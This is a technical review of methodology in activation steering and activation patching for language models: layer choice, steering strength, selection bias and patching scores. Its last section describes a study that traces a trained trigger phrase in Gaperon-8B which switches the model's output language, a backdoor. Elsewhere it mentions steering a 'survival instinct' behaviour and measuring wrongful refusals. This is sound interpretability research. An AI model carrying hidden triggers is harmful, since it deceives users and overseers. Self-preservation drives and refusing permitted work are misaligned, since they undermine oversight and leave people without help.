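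Suppose, for example, that a multiplier of 1 adds a vector 5% as long as the residual stream at layer A and 15% as long at layer B. Each percentage point of relative length raises the behaviour score by 2 at A and by 1 at B, up to 20%. A search over layers with the multiplier fixed at 1 finds a gain of 10 at A and 15 at B, so it selects B. With the best multiplier for each layer, the gain would be 40 at A and 20 at B.

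A search can also misjudge a good layer because the multiplier is too strong for it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the effect of steering rose with relative strength, peaked at low to intermediate values and then fell as the output degraded. A search at one strength may test one layer near its peak and another well past it.

Panickssery and colleagues also took the vector from layer 13 of the 7B model and added it at other layers. It worked better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. If the vector kept its length, it was longer relative to the residual stream at the earlier layers, which may partly explain why it worked better there. The drop is harder to explain this way, because the stream would have to grow abruptly near layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has used the information that the vector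 changes.

Raj's search is less restrictive. It first tests coefficients of +1 and −1 at every layer, then tests coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers centred on the best one. It selects the layer with the largest combined gain from steering in both directions. Layers more than four places from the initial best layer are tested only at +1 and −1, so part of the problem remains.

Robertson and colleagues searched layer and coefficient together, with 50 trials for each concept. Some concepts responded well over a wide range of settings, while others needed a specific combination and lost much of the effect after a small change in either. They argue that testing every concept at the same layer can make one look impossible to steer when the problem is the setting.

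### Model, behaviour or score?

Raj applied the same search to seven behaviours in four models:

| Model | Layers in model | Layers chosen | Fractional depth | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67 |

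In these results, the best depth varies far more between models than between behaviours. Averaged over the four models, the best depth for each behaviour lies between 0.47 and 0.50, whereas the averages for each model range from 0.41 to 0.67. The first three models agree closely, perhaps partly because all three have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

The format of the test may also hide differences between behaviours. Raj scored all seven behaviours by the probability of one of two answer options. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers of several models. Both probabilities stayed low in the early layers and then jumped at the same layer. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the layer where a model starts to promote answer options differs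 between models. If steering has to act before that layer, behaviours tested in this format would tend to share a best layer within each model, whatever they were about.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the best layer varied much more between behaviours. For refusal, it was layer 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral, but for toxicity it was 10, 20 and 21, respectively. The study used a different kind of vector, restricted to directions in which the model's loss curves little, and chose the layer where steering backfired least often. Steering still backfired up to 71% of the time at the chosen layers, so some of these choices were between poor options, and small differences may have decided them.

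*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* selects a depth of about 0.8 for its Qwen3 models, almost twice the average depth for Raj's Llama and Mistral models. The model family could explain much of the gap, because later layers also worked best in Raj's only Qwen model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. But that model is instruction-tuned and comes from an earlier series, while the Qwen3 models were only pretrained, so the shared family name is weak evidence for this explanation.

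The way each experiment is scored probably contributes too. In the Qwen3 experiment, a vector for Paris added near the last layer can increase the score almost directly by raising the logit of "Paris". Sycophancy has no single corresponding word, so a sycophancy vector has to change which of two options the model prefers, and this probably requires several more layers of computation.

Neither study can separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the score, because each used one type of score for everything it steered. The studies also searched different ranges of layers. The Qwen3 search stopped at a depth of 0.8, and Raj's first pass used a fixed coefficient, so it may have missed late layers that needed stronger steering. A direct test would steer both concepts and behaviours in the same models, over the same range of layers and relative strengths.

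### Layer patterns across model families

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether steering methods developed on a few models work on others, using up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in the prompt without them.

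For each model-task pair, every layer was tried, and the best result was compared with the model's accuracy when given five examples.

| Method | Reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of combinations | 20% |
| Function vectors, best strength and number of heads | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but found no clear pattern that explained the failures.

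The first two rows also show how much conclusions about layers depend on the other settings. Da Silva and colleagues note that a function vector built from a few heads can have a small norm compared with the residual stream, so they tried multipliers up to 64. With the default multiplier of 1, many combinations that can work would have seemed to fail at every layer. The search also varied the number of heads, so the improvement does not come from the larger multipliers alone.

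The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer instead of adding a vector. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually with depth. On one TruthfulQA score, it raised Llama 1 7B from 0.41 to 0.52 but Llama 2 7B only from 0.43 to 0.44, and it lowered Qwen 2 7B from 0.58 to 0.51. The sudden jump in answer probabilities may explain the weaker results, because an early layer contains little about either answer for DoLa to compare.

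These results make it risky to assume that a layer chosen in one model will suit another at the same fractional depth. However, they concern in-context tasks and factual answers, so they do not show directly that CAA's best layers fail to transfer to other models.

### Predicting a good layer

If layers do not transfer, researchers need a cheap way to find them in each new model. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′, a measure of how well the steering direction separates the two sets of training examples. They project each activation onto the direction and compute

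d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)),

where the plus and minus signs stand for examples with and without the behaviour. If the two averages are 20 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 5, d′ is 4. Multiplying all activations by ten leaves it at 4, so differences in norm between layers do not distort the ranking.

Hundia and colleagues steered five behaviours in three models at 22 layers and five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. They measured how much of the best layer's improvement they would have got by testing only the layers with the highest d′. The table gives medians over behaviours and models.

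| Test and source of the vector | Highest-d′ layer only | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Trying three layers takes 15 runs and lowers the score only slightly for most vectors, but some large drops don't show up in the medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors read just before the response, the top three layers reached a score of 0.60, compared with 0.97 at the best layer.

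The "best" layer is also only the best of layers 10 to 31, the range used in all three models. This range runs from about a third of the way through Llama-3.1-8B to its last layer, but it ends about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers.

Robertson and colleagues used a related predictor, the average cosine between the differences from individual pairs, measured at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest values reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by an average of 39.8%. Both predictors suggest where to steer but not how strongly, so researchers still have to search for the right strength.

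There may be no single best layer, even for one behaviour. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes some methods that choose a layer separately for each input and others that rank layers once for all inputs.

### Where the vector comes from

Panickssery and colleagues read activations at the answer letter. Other researchers use the last token of the prompt or an average over the response. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared such choices in three models. They steered towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer, and counted an output as a success if it showed the target and stayed readable. The table gives average success rates.

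| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best reading position depends on the text. Only the position changes in each row. With the prompt alone, the last token was better than the average by 14 percentage points, but when the text included an answer, the average was better by 18.

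These figures are the best over many combinations of layer and strength, which favours settings that scored well by chance. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons, choosing the settings on one set of questions and scoring them on another. Reading the last token of the prompt beat averaging over the answer by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. Using a prompt with added examples that broke off just before the target behaviour beat averaging by 0.25, 0.41 and 0.32. Both methods changed the text as well as the position, so these gains of 0.2 to 0.4 do not measure the effect of position alone.

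Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. To test this, they took the vectors averaged over prompt and answer and removed the component along a direction read just before the behaviour. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

Robertson and colleagues found that averages over the response steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt, which seems to conflict with this. But their responses followed a prompt, so the closest match in the table is the average over prompt and answer, which also did well. Hundia and colleagues' results fit this reading. At the best layer, their average score was 0.95 for vectors read just before the response, 0.89 for averages over the response and 0.71 for the response's last token. Almost all of the gap between the first two comes from one behaviour,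 survival instinct.

Vector length could also affect such comparisons. Ye and colleagues chose one range of strengths for each model and construction method, and used it for every source. Unless they also gave the vectors equal length, that range may have covered different relative strengths for different sources.

Padding tokens, which bring texts in a batch to equal length, can distort a layer's average norm just as the first token can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* includes them in the average it uses to scale its vectors. Suppose real tokens have a norm of 100 and padding tokens have a norm of 40. If half the positions are padding, the average is 70, and a coefficient of 0.4 adds a vector of length 28, instead of the 40 it would add if the average covered only real tokens.

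### Where the vector goes

Activation Addition adds its vector at the start of the prompt, while CAA adds its vector at every token after the prompt. In their multiple-choice test, Hundia and colleagues added the vector at a single token, the opening bracket before the answer letter. In a free response of 200 tokens, CAA adds the same vector about 200 times, and each new token also draws on earlier tokens that the vector has already changed. A coefficient that works for multiple choice may therefore be too large for open-ended text. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers in open-ended tests because larger ones made the text worse, and suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow a stronger intervention.

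Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how the effect of a prompt instruction varies across the tokens of a response. They ran the same response with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations. When the instruction asked for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They then trained a small function to set the steering strength at each token from that token's activation, and compared it with a constant strength when both produced equally coherent text.

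In single-layer steering, the variable strength raised the average score for three personality traits from 79 to 91 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 89 to 99 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 in Qwen2.5-7B. With steering at all layers, the two methods scored within one point of each other. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can shift the effect of constant steering to the relevant tokens. Steering the question as well as the response made little difference. Even at one layer, the two methods scored almost the same on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, at 0.900 and 0.903 out of 2.

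## What happens when strength and layer are tuned for a chosen objective?

Researchers usually try several strengths, often at several layers, and report the combination that does best by some criterion, such as the change in behaviour, the quality of the text or the damage to other abilities. The best strength and layer for a given vector can depend on the criterion. Picking the best of many noisy results also inflates the reported effect, unless the researcher tests the chosen combination again on new data.

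### Why the effect rises and then falls

A dose-response curve plots the effect of steering against the coefficient. Typically the effect grows, peaks and then falls as the text breaks down. Wu and colleagues found this shape at the earlier of the two layers they steered in each Gemma 2 model. At the later layers, the concept kept getting more prominent as steering got stronger, but the answers became less relevant to the question at every layer. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the coefficient at which they are compared. For example, one method might score 10 at a coefficient of 1 and 4 at a coefficient of 2, while another scores 6 and 12.

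*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives such curves for a simplified model. Each context has its own vector, a single matrix turns that vector into logits, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts with and without the target concept. Let M(z) be how much higher the average log-probability of token z is in the contexts with the concept. Steering then adds αM(z) to the token's logit, which gives

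p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(x) · e^(αM(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. As α increases, this probability changes at the rate

p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M),

where the average uses the steered probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. A token gains probability until the average overtakes its own M, and then loses it again. Only the tokens with the highest M gain at every strength.

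Suppose a model that can produce only three words is steered towards joy, and M is 0 for "table", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic":

| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 100% |

A score based on the word "happy" peaks near a coefficient of 2, while the total for the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve and never falls. So two papers could report different dose-response curves for the same intervention if one scored a single word and the other scored the whole concept.

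The same model gives the cost of weak steering. The loss on ordinary text rises by about

½ · α² · Var(M),

where the variance is taken within each context and then averaged. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the cost but only roughly doubles the gain. This quadratic growth cannot continue in a real transformer, because a very long vector swamps everything else in the stream before the final normalisation. The prediction then no longer depends on the prompt, and the loss levels off.

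Experiments on eleven language models confirmed most of this. Loss on a million tokens of web text rose as strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths. The share of sampled answers in which a judge model found the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated, which the simplified model doesn't account for. The paper suggests first finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

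A summary of the curve also depends on the range of coefficients. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the logit difference across coefficients. If the effect is 0, 2, 4, 3 and 1 at coefficients from 0 to 4, a line fitted to the first three points has a slope of 2, but a line fitted to all five has a slope of 0.3. The same vector would look almost seven times as steerable over the shorter range.

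### What researchers tune for

The following invented results for one vector show how the objective decides which effect a paper reports:

| Coefficient | Gain in behaviour | Text quality (0–2) | Accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.2 | 20 |

A researcher who wants the largest change in behaviour would choose a coefficient of 3 and report a gain of 24. One who wants the largest product of gain and text quality would choose a coefficient of 2 and report a gain of 20. One who wants the largest gain without losing more than one point of accuracy would choose a coefficient of 1 and report a gain of 12.

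Another possible objective is concept detection, or how well a direction separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Like Hundia and colleagues' measure d′, it takes little compute and can help researchers choose a layer, an SAE feature or the settings for training a vector, but not a coefficient.

Researchers may also choose a setting because it makes a phenomenon visible. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studied how often a model steered off topic stops partway through its answer and starts again. For each SAE feature, the researchers chose a strength that made first attempts score an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted in 7.4% of its answers. With the same strength for all features, the rate peaked at 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

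They also steered the 70B model at layer 33 instead of its SAE's own layer, because that "produced higher-quality results". The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. If they considered restarts when judging quality, the choice of layer favoured the 70B model in this comparison. Searching the layers of all five models by the same rule would make the comparison fairer. The 7.4% therefore comes from settings where restarts are unusually common, and the rate could be much lower under other steering.

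### The best of 15 settings

Choosing the best result biases the estimated effect upward, even when the objective is sound. Suppose 15 settings all have a true effect of 10, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation s of 2. The highest of the 15 results will average about 13.5, which is 1.74s above the true effect. The excess is 0.56s for two settings, 1.16s for five and 2.25s for fifty. A baseline with the same true effect but only one setting would seem 3.5 points worse on average.

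Held-out selection removes this bias by measuring the chosen setting again on new data. The first measurement was probably high partly because noise raised it. The noise in the second measurement is independent of that choice and averages zero, so the expected result is 10. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* used this method for its 15 combinations of layer and strength. The method no longer removes the bias if a researcher sees a disappointing held-out result, searches again and reports a new winner on the same held-out data.

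The bias is usually smaller than 1.74s because some settings really are better than others, and because all settings are usually tested on the same questions, so part of the noise raises or lowers every result together. More data also reduces s. Even with held-out selection, noisy selection data may lead the researcher to pick a setting that performs much worse than the true best one, which especially hurts methods that work only in a narrow range of strengths.

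### How AxBench chose its settings

Wu and colleagues used two objectives in their benchmark, AxBench. To save computing time, they chose training settings such as the learning rate by concept detection on ten of the benchmark's concepts. They then chose the steering factor for each concept by output quality. The model answered ten instructions at each of 14 factors. They used five of the answers to select the best factor and the other five to compute the reported score.

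A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

The held-out half was essential because each factor had so few answers. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of five has a standard deviation of 0.31. The best of 14 equally good factors would then score about 0.53 above their true average by chance, which is more than three times the average score of the SAEs.

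The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
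| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any method but steers worse than the SAEs, so good detection does not guarantee good steering. Choosing training settings by detection performance may therefore have made some methods steer worse than they could have, most obviously the trained steering vector.

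The two SAE rows show whether choosing a better feature changes the ranking. The first version relied on automatically written labels, which may describe a feature badly. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training texts greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also tried recalculating the maximum activations that set the strength, which gave a score of 0.152, and fixing the feature's activation at a chosen value instead of adding to it, which gave 0.088. None of these changes raised the SAEs' score to that of the difference of means. These results do not show how SAEs would rank if researchers chose features by their effect on the output.

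The choice of layer affected the gap more. The difference of means led the label-based SAE features by 0.120 and 0.131 at the earlier layers of the two models, but by only 0.027 and 0.018 at the later ones. Testing only the later layers would have made the two methods look almost equal.

### Steering under a capability budget

Raj chose a layer by the change in behaviour alone, then looked for the coefficient with the largest gain that kept the loss of accuracy within a set budget on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). A coefficient met a one-point budget only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was no worse than −1 point on all three. Raj then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

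| Budget | No steering chosen | Nonzero settings | Passed both held-out tests | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The shares exclude cases where the search found no acceptable steering. With a one-point budget, the search produced a setting that passed both tests in 16% of all 56 cases, compared with 71% with a three-point budget.

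Under the one-point budget, almost all the failures concerned capability. The behavioural effect held up in 23 of the 24 settings, but only 9 stayed within the accuracy limit. The other 15 may have reduced accuracy by less than a point and still failed. Suppose that, on 1,500 questions, steering turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to +1 points. Such a setting would fail about half the time on each benchmark. The search admits it when the noise is favourable, but the noise may be unfavourable on new questions. Under a three-point budget, the same setting would nearly always pass. Raj also warns that small samples may explain part of the low survival rate.

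Selection caused almost no bias in the behavioural results. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on held-out data. The real differences between coefficients were probably large compared with the noise, so chance had little influence on the choice.

Raj compared each of these settings with 20 random directions of equal norm, 20 sign-randomised vectors and 20 KL-matched random directions. CAA's average gain ranged from 0.081 to 0.168 across the four models, while the controls averaged between −0.011 and 0.014. Random directions are expected to average near zero, so a stricter test is whether CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own controls. Depending on the model, it did so at 91–100% of settings against equal-norm directions and 80–91% against KL-matched ones, but only 53–96% against sign-randomised vectors.

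The tuning also favoured CAA, because Raj chose the layer and coefficient that suited the CAA vector and tested the controls at that layer without searching for their best settings. The learned direction therefore beats random ones at a layer where it works well. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain if the random directions were tuned in the same way.

A capability budget limits losses only on the capabilities it measures. At the settings chosen under the three-point budget, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell by an average of 10.2 points, although with just 64 questions, the drop was clearly distinguishable from noise in only 14 of 56 cases. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* similarly found that several methods improved TruthfulQA scores but substantially lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K. The paper's method weakens or switches off steering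 for prompts unlike those used to build it, instead of using one tuned strength for every prompt.

The behavioural objective can be just as narrow. Raj tuned steering on multiple-choice questions, then asked the models for free text, which a judge model scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steering was negative or positive.

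### Rankings once side effects count

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on a broader set of side effects. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, measures how strongly the output expresses a concept and how much steering worsens eleven other scores, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and wrongful refusals. They expressed each loss as a share of that score's full range and averaged the eleven results. Every single-layer method intervened at layer 20 in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

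Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which sets a separate strength for each token, beat prompting on AxBench's overall score when applied at all layers. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, or 11–12% of each score's range. But when all eleven side effects were counted, no activation method at any tested strength produced stronger concept expression than prompting with less damage.

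A user who cares little about side effects might still prefer the per-token method, which expresses the concept more strongly than prompting. To test whether the result depended on weighting the eleven scores equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no method beat prompting on both counts. These figures fell to 89% and 92% when the weights were concentrated on a few scores. The ranking of methods also varied with the side effect measured, and the ranking by wrongful refusals often differed from the others.

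Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method by its overall score on the same English prompts they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. The bias should be small, because each average covers about 5,000 answers. It also favors steering, since most steering methods had 14 strengths to choose from and prompting had only one setting, so it cannot explain why steering failed to beat prompting.

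The chosen factors alone are a poor measure of how strong the interventions were. In the 2B model, the best factor was 0.8 for the difference of means and 14 for RePS, a method that trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But every factor on the grid for RePS was ten times the corresponding one for the difference of means. The best RePS factor is therefore 17.5 times as large as the other, but only 1.75 times as large when the two grids are put on the same scale.

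SteerScope also retested both ways of choosing SAE features, using newly generated training data and one factor for all concepts. On 50 text concepts in the 2B model, the difference of means improved the overall score by at least 0.1, but neither SAE version did. The SAEs therefore still performed poorly after the change in tuning, although a single factor may suit them badly if their best strength varies between concepts.

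Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tasks. On MMLU, reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the direction and didn't come from small disturbances in general. They are compatible with the theory of steering strength, which predicts a rise in the average loss of a perfectly trained model, because accuracy on a particular test can still improve when average loss rises.

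A tuned strength may also fail to suit new prompts. Yang and colleagues chose factors on English prompts and tested them unchanged in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the difference of means in the 2B model, concept expression rose by 0.31 in both English and the other languages, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others, and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. A weaker setting might well have been better in those languages, but a researcher who measured only concept expression would have had no reason to look for one.

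## Which patching choices change the components that appear to matter?

Activation patching has no coefficient to tune, but researchers still choose the second prompt, which run receives the saved activation, how many layers to patch at once and how to score the result. In one well-studied task, altering different words in the second prompt changed which attention heads appeared to help the model, and only one head was in both sets.

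### The normalised patching effect

Most patching studies use a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which changes or destroys the information behind that answer. Let "The Louvre is in" be the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" the corrupted one, and score each run by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and computes

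effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch left the score at its corrupted value, and 1 means it restored the clean score. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model even further from "Paris".

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The table also gives each run's two-way probability, which is the probability of "Paris" if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only options.

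| Run | Logit difference | Effect | Two-way probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1 | 98.2% | 1 |
| Corrupted | −2 | 0 | 11.9% | 0 |
| Patch of a helpful component | 1 | 0.50 | 73.1% | 0.71 |
| Patch of a harmful component | −4 | −0.33 | 1.8% | −0.12 |

Probability makes the helpful component look stronger and the harmful one weaker than the logit difference does. The corrupted prompt has already lowered the probability of "Paris" to 12%, so even a component that reduced it to zero would score only −0.14, while scores based on the logit difference have no lower limit.

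The effect of a patch is the gain in score divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. A gain of 3 in logit difference is therefore an effect of 0.50 when the gap is 6, but 0.25 when the gap is 12. Prompts with small gaps can also distort an average. If one prompt has a gap of 6 and a gain of 3, and another has a gap of 0.5 and a gain of 1, their effects are 0.5 and 2. The average effect is 1.25, but dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.62.

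Papers handle small gaps differently. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) keeps them but caps the results at the 5th and 95th percentiles. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), an effect of 1 does not mean full restoration, because one of the two scored tokens is not an answer to the clean prompt. The gap, about 10 to 13 logits, serves only as a common scale.

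### One task under eight sets of choices

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared these choices in models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, indirect object identification, the model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They restored the clean output of one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

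Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt in two ways. The first replaces one name with another, so changing the second "John" to "Mary", for example, makes "John" the right answer. The second adds Gaussian noise to a name's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The noise method comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, and Zhang and Nanda kept its noise level of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

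| Corrupted names | Method | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | swap | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | swap | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
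| First "John" and "Mary" | swap | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | swap | probability | 9.9 | none |
| First "John" and "Mary" | noise | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | noise | probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

The choice of names to corrupt makes the largest difference. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as "name movers", which copy a name to the output. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are "S-inhibition" heads, which keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. Corrupting the second "John" reveals these three heads but misses at least two name movers. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones reveals all three name movers, at least when measured by logit difference, but none of the S-inhibition heads. A restored S-inhibition head can probably still direct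 the name movers to the position where "Mary" stood, but that position now holds another name.

Whether patching detects head 11.10, which works against the right answer, depends on the score used. With the second "John" changed to "Mary", the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, short of the roughly −0.027 needed for detection. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so patching a harmful head could lower it further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither harmful head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

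Under noise, the probability score had the wrong sign for head 0.10, making it appear harmful when it normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared, and they suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts, but under noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". An intact mechanism might also split its attention evenly without information about which name is repeated, so this result alone is weak evidence of damage. Restoring the S-inhibition heads provides stronger evidence, because it brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise.

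### Noise against swapped words in other tasks

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and argued from the results that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of facts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. When they used noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead swapped one subject for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

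However, noise does not always exaggerate peaks. In GPT-J, swapping numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication. The location of a peak can also vary with the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced factual recall to early MLPs in Llama models but to early attention layers in Qwen models.

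In a third task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. How much the heads found by the two methods overlapped depended on the score. Zhang and Nanda describe them as mostly disjoint, but by logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, and three of them were the same. Under noise, head 6.1 hurt performance when scored by logit difference but helped when scored by probability.

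The concern about noise also applies to a more recent 8B model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. To find where the model assembles the phrase, they corrupted the phrase and then restored the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. On 30 prompts, they compared corruption by noise with corruption by common English words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 the patch restored 1% of the gap under noise and 47% with English words.

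Kulumba and colleagues suggest that noise damages the phrase's positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 cannot build on the restored activation. Noise narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted scores (the median corrupted score was −0.9 under noise and −2.4 with English words), and it lowered the early effect. They had expected noise to widen the gap and so inflate the percentages. They also conclude that the recovery curve bends at layers 4 and 5 under both methods, but with English words nearly half of the recovery had happened by layer 3, and they did not test layer 4.

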